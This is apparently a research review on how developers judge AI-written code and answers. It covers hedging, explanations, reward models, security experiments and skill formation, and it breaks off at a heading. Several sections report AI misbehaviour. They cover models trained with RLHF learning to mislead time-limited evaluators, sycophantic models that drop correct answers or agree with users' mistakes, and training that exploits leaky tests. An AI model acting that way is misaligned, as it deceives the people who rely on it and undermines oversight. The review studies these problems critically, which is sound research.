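Current models do not yet reliably use wording that reflects their confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They estimated a model's confidence in a statement by asking the question again several times and checking how often the new answers contradicted the statement. They then calculated the average confidence for statements with each hedge, such as "I think".

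Predictions of GPT-5's confidence based on these averages were off by an average of 11 percentage points for new answers from the same set of questions, and by 26 points for a different set. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with errors of 8 and 12 points, but its hedges all reflected nearly the same level of confidence. A developer who has learned what "I think" means in a model's answers on one topic may therefore misread it on another.

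Training can help a model's wording reflect its confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that estimates a model's confidence in each claim and trains the model to add a hedge that fits. But even a well-chosen hedge can be misread, because readers differ widely in how much doubt they take the same phrase to express, as *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out.

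### Structure and references

One of the 12 programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study recognised ChatGPT's answers by their "header, body, summary format". Five said that formatting and appearance affected which answer they preferred, although the researchers had given both answers the same fonts and code styling. The study can't separate the effect of layout from the effect of content, but a model can produce a tidy layout just as easily for a wrong answer as for a correct one.

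References to authority can also make an answer look well supported. For *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot replies from real conversations between 2023 and 2025. They searched for wording that appealed to research, experts or other outside authorities and found it in 31.9% of the replies, while only 1.33% contained a web address. About a third of the appeals in a small sample were false matches, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. Some links may also have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, a phrase like "according to the official documentation" often came without a link the reader could follow.

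### When explanations expose errors

A full explanation can also help a reader catch a mistake. If an AI system recommends `scores.sort()` in JavaScript and says that it compares the scores as numbers, the developer can look up that claim and find that it is false. With only the code, the developer would have no explicit claim to check.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested several kinds of explanation on 125 high-school graduates. The participants judged answers to university entrance problems in maths, physics and chemistry that most of them couldn't solve. Half the answers were wrong.

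| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their results are slightly more favourable than that, since arguments for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only 4. But these arguments helped only with right answers. People detected 46% of wrong answers with no explanation, 42% with arguments for the answer, and 53% with arguments on both sides. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences this small could be due to chance.

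A smaller study suggests that a moderate amount of explanation may help people catch errors better than very little. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge 15 pieces of GPT-5 reasoning, seven of which contained a planted error. People caught an estimated 54% of the errors in medium-length texts, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and each estimate rests on only two or three questions because the seven errors were spread over three lengths.

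The planted errors were also unusually easy to catch, because the researchers changed only the conclusion and left the reasoning intact. Anyone who followed the steps could see that they didn't lead to the stated answer. When a model's explanation supports its wrong answer, there is no such contradiction, and the reader needs outside knowledge or a test to find the error.

### From quiz questions to developers' questions

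Steyvers and colleagues say it is still unknown whether their results apply to longer, open-ended questions, which include most of what developers ask. Developers usually know more about the subject than the people in these experiments did. They can also run the code and read the documentation, while the trivia participants were told not to look anything up.

Developers may also start out more sceptical. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), 64.9% of reviewers said they initially trusted AI-written ones less than human-written ones, while only 10.9% said they trusted them more. But a good explanation may restore some of that trust. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that people trusted an AI review tool more when it explained its comments fully than when it gave little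 or no explanation.

Open questions also make a model's confidence less useful. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked nine models for an answer and a confidence figure. On hard factual questions, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.45. When it could choose from four options, it was right 73% of the time and the error fell to 0.04. Developers rarely supply options, so matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence would probably help them less on hard questions than it helped in the multiple-choice experiments.

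In real conversations, users respond only weakly to hedges. Biswas and Lin found that in chats that began with a request for technical help, a hedged reply made users slightly more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, relative to moving on, and slightly less likely to dispute the answer. The records don't show whether users ran the code or checked other sources.

The closest test on programmers is *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). Kaufman, Murali and colleagues asked 86 Python users, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what must be true of a program's result. Some assertions came with an AI-written comment in plain English. Overall, the comments did not make the programmers' judgements more accurate, and the researchers found no evidence that experienced programmers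 did better.

Incomplete comments were the most misleading. One assertion required a list to be sorted, to contain only items found in two other lists, and to have no duplicates. Its incomplete comment left out the condition about duplicates. Programmers judged 54.3% of the assertions correctly with incomplete comments, compared with 62.7% with no comment. That difference may be due to chance, but they did significantly worse with incomplete comments than with complete ones. They were also more confident with incomplete comments than with none (4.25 against 3.99 on a scale from 0 to 5).

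## How training on human approval affects errors

Wrong answers may sound right partly because of how AI companies train their models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common post-training method, trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model that predicts their ratings, rate highly. Raters can only give lower ratings for errors they notice, so this training can remove those errors and leave the rest.

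### From comparisons to a trained model

RLHF starts with people comparing outputs. A rater sees a question with two answers and picks the better one. From many such choices the company trains a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give in this form:

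P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two answers. If they are equal, the formula predicts that raters will split evenly. It predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A if A's reward is one point higher, and 88% if it is two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

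The reward model then stands in for the raters. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an automatic procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages large departures from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal end point of this process:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

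The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is the strength of the training. A higher β moves the model further towards high-reward answers.

### Two wrong answers to one question

Suppose a language model gives one of two wrong answers to the question about sorting scores in JavaScript. One is `scores.sorted()`, which stops with an error message because JavaScript lists have no such command. The other is `scores.sort()`, which runs but puts 80 before 9.

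Raters try both lines on the numbers 3, 1 and 2. Suppose 60% of them notice only the crash and choose `scores.sort()`, while the other 40% know that both lines are wrong and pick one at random. `scores.sort()` then wins 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to score it about 1.39 points higher (the natural logarithm of 80/20).

If the model originally gave the two answers equally often, training with β = 1 makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of `scores.sort()`, and β = 2 makes them 16 to 1. At 16 to 1, about 94% of the answers contain the hidden error. Every answer is still wrong, but readers with the same knowledge as the raters now miss about 56% of the errors, up from 30%.

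The right answer, `scores.sort((a, b) => a - b)`, would still beat the hidden error. The 60% who can't tell the two apart would choose at random and the other 40% would choose correctly, so the right answer would win 70% of the time. Training on approval therefore favours correct answers too, as long as the model can produce them. The danger is greatest on questions where the model rarely finds the right answer and can raise its score mainly by making its errors less visible.

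### An experiment with timed evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with real people. They used two small models that are now obsolete, Llama-2-7B for reading-comprehension questions and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model based on people's judgements of such arguments, and another with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. In the programming task, the model wrote Python solutions to competition-style problems. People in a pilot study checked such programs with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that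 passed the two simplest tests.

Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes per answer and access to the passage. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' mistakes, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
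|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

True correctness hardly changed in any of the three. The last column is the false positive rate. Subtracting it from 100% gives the approximate detection rate, which for programs fell from about 70% to 52%. It is approximate because evaluators who were unsure counted as not approving. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and ran slightly more tests, so the drop wasn't due to less effort.

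Although nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone, after training they argued more coherently for their wrong answers to the reading questions. Their wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the evaluators' simple tests.

As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the training with a reward for correctness. An answer to a reading question earned the reward only if it was right, and a program earned it only if it passed every test for its problem (34 tests on average). Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate increased much less than in the original training, and people who judged the programs became more confident and better calibrated. This suggests that the faulty reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made the errors harder to spot.

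### A failed replication

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) later reported serious faults in the reading experiment. The training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. According to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories. Because the language model usually had no way to find the right answer, and the reward model had no way to recognise it, training could improve little except how persuasive the arguments were.

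The critics repaired the setup that used the general reward model by giving both models the full story, switching to the newer Llama 3.1 and having it reason step by step before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly. But the newer model or the reasoning step also made a difference, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result, as the critics' summary suggests it does.

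Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. Their reply appears on the forum LessWrong with a version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that popular training software often cuts long inputs and that real raters have no time to check a long article. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback can create an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment exaggerates its size.

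The programming result has held up better and is closer to what developers do. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of solutions, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect. The result is based on ten students, however, and barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.049). The critics did not repeat any of the human evaluations, so it is unknown whether people would also miss more of the repaired reading model's remaining errors.

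### Length and confidence

Reward models are easier to study than people, because researchers can give them two versions of an answer and compare the scores. Training will tend to exaggerate any feature that raises the score without making the answer better.

Length is the best-known example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that people rated longer answers higher, and that length had the strongest association with ratings of all the features studied, nearly three times that of lists and headings. Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more list-like, more flattering or more full of jargon, then compared the choices of reward models with those of human judges. On average, these features had a slightly negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with a strong reward model's (+0.36). The reward model had learned from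 patterns in its training data to favour these features, though the judges did not.

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the bias towards long answers, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. The oldest favoured long answers, while several newer ones penalised length so heavily that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long right one.

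All five reward models also favoured confident wording. They usually scored a wrong answer lower when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" than when it didn't. Adding the same hedge to right answers reduced the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by 22.6% on average. Training an AI with such a reward model would discourage hedges that could warn readers, which may be one reason so few wrong answers contain them.

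Correcting one bias can make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Llama-3.2-3B with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A company that shortens its model's answers because long ones persuade readers too easily could therefore end up with answers that are wrong more often and sound more certain.

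### Agreement with the user's mistakes

A developer might write, "JavaScript's `sort` handles numbers correctly, so why are my scores in the wrong order?" A useful answer has to contradict the claim about `sort`. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to go along with a user's mistaken view.

Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that light training increases sycophancy if answers that agree with a user's mistake have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy increased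 on those questions and decreased on the others.

Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they hold the same mistaken belief. A rater who also thinks that `sort` handles numbers will mark down a reply that contradicts this, and the reward model will learn from that choice. Fein and colleagues found that even reward models that could identify the right answer on their own favored answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

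Part of the problem arises before RLHF. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of open models from five families before and after the stages of post-training. Most had 7 to 8 billion parameters. Models fresh from pretraining already shifted towards an answer that the user suggested in the question. The tendency to give up a correct answer after an objection mostly appeared later, but it was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies before any training on preferences. In one family, the preference stage reduced this tendency.

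The objection in this test was "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which contains no argument. The released models dropped more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named a different answer instead, post-trained models switched to it 61% to 100% of the time. The test used multiple-choice questions and models that answered without reasoning first, so current commercial models may drop correct answers less often. Still, if a model drops an answer when a developer challenges it, that is little evidence that the answer was wrong.

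### Training on tests

For code, companies can replace the rater's opinion with a test, so a program that looks right but fails the test gets no reward. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that test results are widely regarded as the most reliable reward for coding agents.

How much test-based rewards help depends on the tests. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two simple tests in their main experiment and the full set in the control. Training with two tests made wrong programs harder to catch, while training with the full set made more programs correct. The tests in real training sets can also have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, which found that the tests for 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. Unlike a rater's occasional mistakes, these gaps don't average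 out. If the tests for a sorting task use only 10, 25 and 40, JavaScript's `scores.sort()` earns the full reward every time, even though it compares numbers as text and would put 100 before 25.

Formal verification, which proves that a program meets its specification for every possible input, would close such gaps. But the proof software usually needs extra annotations, and *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) identifies writing these annotations as the main practical obstacle.

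A simple right-or-wrong reward also gives a lucky guess the same credit as a well-founded answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), such training made the model Qwen3-8B more accurate at maths but raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. The model became worse calibrated about its own answers, unlike the people in Wen and colleagues' control, who became better calibrated about the programs. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes having the model state its confidence and subtracting from its reward the squared gap between that figure and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A wrong answer given with 90% confidence then loses 0.81 points, and one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01.

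Much of what developers ask can't be tested this way. Running a program can show that a line of sorting code works, but not that the explanation beside it is true. Many of the errors Kabir and colleagues found were in explanations. A quick test also can't show whether a database will suit a project in three years. Where no exact checker exists, companies fall back on learned rewards, which *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) calls fragile.

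Rewarding only the final answer does not solve this either. In the reading-comprehension part of Wen and colleagues' control experiment, the model was not rewarded for its explanations, which were generally unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure. To get useful explanations, a company has to score them too, either by how much people like them or, as some researchers have tried, by how easy they are to check.

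## How developers judge answers, and what they miss

Training doesn't remove all of a model's errors, so developers have to notice the rest with the knowledge, time and tools they have. Few experiments have measured how well people do this. In some, participants judge answers or code that the researchers supply. In others, they write a program with AI help and then say whether they think it is secure.

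### Twelve programmers and eight questions

In the last part of their study, Kabir and colleagues asked 12 programmers to judge answers to eight Stack Overflow questions. Eleven were students and one was a professional software engineer, and all had at least three years of programming experience. For each question, they read one answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and one from a person, in the same format and without labels. ChatGPT got five of the eight questions wrong.

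Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average, which gave them about four minutes for each pair of answers. They could search the web, read documentation and run the code, but they couldn't consult Stack Overflow or put the same question to ChatGPT.

Participants missed 39% of the wrong answers. In some ways the task was easier than ordinary work, because the researchers asked them to look for mistakes and put a second answer next to the first. But a developer at work can try an answer in the program it is meant for and may have more than four minutes.

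Participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time, and 77% of the answers they preferred in those cases were wrong. Random choices would have produced a share of about 62.5%, because ChatGPT got that proportion of the questions wrong. This baseline is approximate, since most participants didn't reach all eight questions. In the study's 56 pairs of ratings, participants chose ChatGPT about 20 times, and about 15 of those answers were wrong, compared with the 12 or 13 expected from random choices. Chance alone would produce a result at least this high about 18% of the time, so the 77% figure is weak evidence that wrong answers attracted participants. Still, they preferred ChatGPT in about 15 of the roughly 35 comparisons where it was wrong.

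Six of the 12 participants blamed their misses on a lack of expertise. Kabir and colleagues found no significant relation between how well participants knew a topic and whether they overlooked errors, but the study was too small to rule one out. With about 35 judgements of wrong answers, a statistical test would usually fail to detect a difference even if participants missed 30% of errors on familiar topics and 50% on unfamiliar ones. Participants could also skip topics they didn't know, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

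The 39% comes from so few judgements that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 56%. The uncertainty is even greater because the same 12 people judged the same five wrong answers.

Multiplying the 52% error rate from the researchers' analysis by the 39% miss rate gives about 20%, the share of answers that would be wrong without the reader noticing. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different samples. The researchers measured the error rate on 517 questions and counted an answer as wrong if it had a single faulty sentence. The miss rate depends on how hard the errors in five particular answers were to spot. Both rates are for GPT-3.5, and a newer model would change the error rate and probably the miss rate too.

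### What each kind of check can catch

All 12 participants ran code from at least one answer. Ten said they read answers for flaws in the logic, seven looked up unfamiliar terms and read documentation, and four compared the two answers. These checks catch different errors, as do tests, which compare a program's output with a known correct result:

| Check | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
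|---|---|---|
| Reading for sense | Contradictions, replies to a different question | False claims that fit together |
| Reading documentation | Invented commands, false or outdated descriptions | Real commands used for the wrong job |
| Running the code | Syntax errors, missing functions, crashes | Wrong results that look right, false explanations |
| Testing against known results | Wrong logic in the cases tested | Cases nobody thought of |
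| Comparing answers | Points on which the answers differ | Mistakes that both answers contain |

The sorting line `scores.sort()` passes the first check because it looks like what the developer asked for. The documentation would reveal the mistake, but few people look up a command whose name seems self-explanatory. Running or testing the line reveals the mistake only if the numbers differ in length, and comparing it with another answer helps only if that answer uses the longer, correct version.

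Reading documentation can even make a conceptual error more convincing. For example, a reader might find that every sentence of ChatGPT's reply about encapsulation matches the documentation. To catch the error, the reader has to reread the question and check whether the reply answers it.

Developers also miss detectable errors when checking takes more time than they are willing to spend. Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often failed to spot errors when checking an answer meant running it in a development environment or going through long documentation.

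Running code is also more informative in some programming languages than in others. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) analysed 86,726 errors from programs that seven models wrote in four languages. The errors occurred either during compilation (translation into a form the computer can run) or while the programs were running. Some languages detect certain faults at runtime that others let pass without warning. For instance, if a program tries to read the eleventh item in a list of ten, Python stops with an error message, but C may carry on with whatever data lies next in memory. The study did not count mistakes like the sorting line, where the program runs normally but gives the wrong result.

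A developer can also check an answer with another AI system. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 software professionals in Bangladesh, and nine said they used another AI tool to cross-check code. This works to the extent that the two systems make different mistakes, but different models sometimes make the same ones. Five leading models of 2026 had 104 invented package names in common.

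### Experiments with insecure code

Security faults are especially hard to notice, because an insecure program usually works normally until someone attacks it. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave five security-related tasks to 47 people, most of them students. An assistant that ran on Codex, a now-obsolete OpenAI model, was available to 33 of the participants, and the other 14 worked without AI. Both groups could search the web.

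| Task | Fully secure answers, with AI | Fully secure answers, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message | 3% | 21% |
| Limiting access to one folder | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number in C | 21% | 14% |

In a study by Perry and colleagues, people with an AI assistant did worse on four of the five tasks, yet on every task they were more confident on average that their code was secure. The group without AI was so small that each person accounts for 7 percentage points. When the researchers combined the tasks and allowed for people's backgrounds, the difference in security fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

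A much-quoted figure from the study concerns SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text, such as a name. According to the paper's text, 36% of people with AI wrote code open to this attack, compared with 7% of those without. But the paper's results table implies 21% for the second group, or three people instead of one, and a difference that small could be due to chance.

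The recordings show how careful people submitted insecure code. One participant got a function for signing messages from the assistant, learned from an error message that it needed another library, fixed that, wrote tests and submitted the code once it passed. The function signed messages correctly but was insecure. In the C task, another participant's tests didn't reveal that the program had reserved too little memory for its output. Both participants had checked whether the code worked, which can reveal little about whether it is safe.

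*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment with 44 professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that then ran on GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let an application read a user's Gmail inbox with the user's permission. On the harder Gmail task, 91% of those with Copilot produced working code, compared with 45% of those without. Developers with Copilot took 23 minutes on average, and those without took 62.

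None of the programs was fully secure, whether or not the developer used Copilot, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. In the connection task, for example, nobody included a check that the certificate matches the server's name, which stops an attacker from posing as the server. The program connects without this check, so running it doesn't show that the check is missing.

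Few developers recognised the problem. Afterwards, they disagreed that they had solved the task securely for only 3 of the 44 tasks done with Copilot and 8 of the 44 done without it. Neutral answers did not count as disagreement, so others may have had doubts. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the low numbers in both suggest that the main problem was missing knowledge, which Copilot didn't supply. Only two developers raised security with Copilot on their own initiative.

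The largest of these security experiments found no harm from AI. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build part of a web application without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. They scored each working program from 0 to 5, giving one point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided. Programs averaged 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini, but the differences were not statistically significant. About 19% of programs built with AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 40% of those built without it. About 95% of programs in all groups were open to cross-site request forgery, in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

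These experiments don't show that AI assistance makes code less secure in general. Perry and colleagues used the oldest model and had the smallest group without AI. Mousavi and colleagues also review two other small studies. In one, an assistant increased critical security bugs by less than 10%. In the other, Copilot improved security, but only on complex tasks. The more consistent finding is that people often fail to recognise insecure code, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

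### Experience and complexity

More experienced programmers did somewhat better in Jost and colleagues' experiment. About five extra years of programming raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23% or 43%, depending on which of the paper's two figures is right. Security experience, which ranged from a short course to a job in the field, made no significant difference. One participant trusted Gemini's code because they didn't know enough about security to judge it.

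In Perry and colleagues' database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's outputs, while people with it copied 7%. In the folder task, people who gave insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people who gave secure answers. Knowledge may have made people more suspicious, or suspicion may have led them to check more. Kaufman and colleagues tested programmers on AI-written assertions and found no evidence that experience helped. Expertise probably helps most when it covers the particular mistake, and years of programming are a crude measure of that.

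The complexity of the code also affects what people miss. In a 2026 experiment by Singh and colleagues, which *Plausible Is Not Enough* summarises, 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code change. They accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Labelling the change as written by a person or an AI had no clear effect. But a smaller experiment with 28 students found that they checked AI-written code more thoroughly in some ways, and did better, when they knew where it came from. If labels have only a weak effect, developers can't rely on being generally wary of AI to catch errors in long, complex changes, which coding agents often produce.

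### What developers say about trust and checking

In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), more than 87% of respondents had some trust in the output of AI tools, up from 31% in 2025. The comparison is misleading because the 2026 answers came with conditions. The 87% includes 48% who trust output when they can easily verify it and 16% who trust it only for low-risk tasks. Another 16% trust it for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 7% trust it for important decisions too. If only the last two groups count as trusting AI, trust seems to have fallen from 31% to 23%.

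Much of this trust depends on verification. Jahan and colleagues also surveyed 137 professionals in June 2026, and 89.8% said they always or often verify AI-generated code before using it. The most common method was manual review (78.1%), followed by automated tests (46.0%) and checking documentation (45.3%). Manual review relies on reading the code, which can't show what a program does when it runs.

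The answers were somewhat inconsistent. When asked how often they verify AI code, 3.6% said rarely or never, but when asked about their methods, 10.2% chose "rarely validate". Such surveys can also overstate how common checking is, because people know they are supposed to do it. A high reported rate of checking also doesn't mean that the checks are thorough. One respondent admitted to submitting AI code without review because of a deadline. Another developer had generated about 65,000 lines in five days and, after two weeks of reviewing, still hadn't opened every file.

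Reviewers say they are stricter with AI-written changes than with human-written ones. In the survey behind *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. For AI-written changes, they were also more likely to rely on working through the critical cases themselves (55.2% compared with 28.5%) and less likely to accept test coverage as enough evidence.

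### What project records show

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined pull requests to open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written changes that projects merged had no public record of human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for human-written changes.

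The early figure doesn't prove that developers lied about their habits, since someone can read an agent's code carefully before submitting it and leave no trace, and the people in the surveys may work on different kinds of projects. But in 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work, compared with 21.5% for human-written changes. If that developer's review counts as independent, which is debatable, agent-written changes get more independent review than human-written ones; otherwise, they get less.

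Studies also disagree about how much reviewers discuss AI-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that reviewers discussed agent-written changes less and that projects merged them several times faster. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code. Both could be right if reviewers pay little attention to many AI-written changes but have more questions about those they do examine.

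Some recorded reviews may also involve little human judgement. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study by Duma and colleagues in which automated agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-written changes. The people involved were often steering the agent that wrote the code rather than independently inspecting its work.

Reviewers' attention may also fade with practice. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Yu and colleagues, which found that individual reviewers approved more agent-written changes and commented on fewer over time. That could happen even as more changes get a reviewer. It could also be a reasonable response to better code. The records show approvals and comments but not missed errors, so they can't show which explanation is right.

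## What developers learn when AI supplies the answer

Much of the knowledge developers use to check an answer comes from earlier work, including their own mistakes. Someone who has spent half an hour finding out why `scores.sort()` put 80 before 9 will probably not trust a bare `sort()` again. If an AI system writes the line correctly, the developer never meets the problem. Several research groups have tested how much people learn when AI does part of the work. Most measured comprehension, the ability to say what a piece of code does, why, and where it is wrong.

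### Learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to use Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

Half of the participants, chosen at random, got a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. The other half had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that prints a line every second while other functions run, and a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Participants then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on finding errors in Trio code, reading it and explaining its concepts.

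Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.010). The paper reports this as a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. Both figures are percentage points of the full quiz score. The averages usually quoted are about 50% with AI and 67% without, so the AI group's average was about a quarter lower than the other group's.

The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.738. This is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person without AI did better than about 77% of those with it.

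AI saved little time, and the difference in average completion time was not significant (p = 0.391). However, all 26 people with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it did not. Participants were new to Trio, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, and only four had three years or less. People without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience, so the result doesn't seem limited to beginners.

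The gap was widest on debugging questions and narrowest on reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors, a median of three compared with one for those with AI. Some errors involved Trio itself. For example, Python gives a warning if a programmer calls certain Trio functions without the keyword `await`, and fixing the problem requires some grasp of how Trio runs functions. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI. The researchers also hadn't included the comparison by question type in their preregistered plan.

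Participants took the quiz right after the tasks, received a flat fee and had no reason to think they would need Trio again. A developer who will use the library all year has more reason and more chances to learn it.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people in the AI group into six patterns:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
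|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

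The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and someone who already understood this kind of programming would have found it easier both to ask about concepts and to do well on the quiz. The scores therefore don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations. Comparing the better half of the AI users with everyone in the group without AI is also unfair, because that group included people who would have struggled with any tool.

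People who repeatedly asked for help with errors were the slowest and scored lowest, but they may have asked more because they were already struggling. To find out whether a way of using AI protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to it at random. Each average also comes from only two to seven people.

Nine participants retyped the assistant's code and nine pasted it, and the two groups had about the same quiz scores. This comparison isn't randomised either, but it counts against the popular advice to retype AI code instead of pasting it, because it gives no sign that typing alone helps people learn.

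### Understanding a program that an agent wrote

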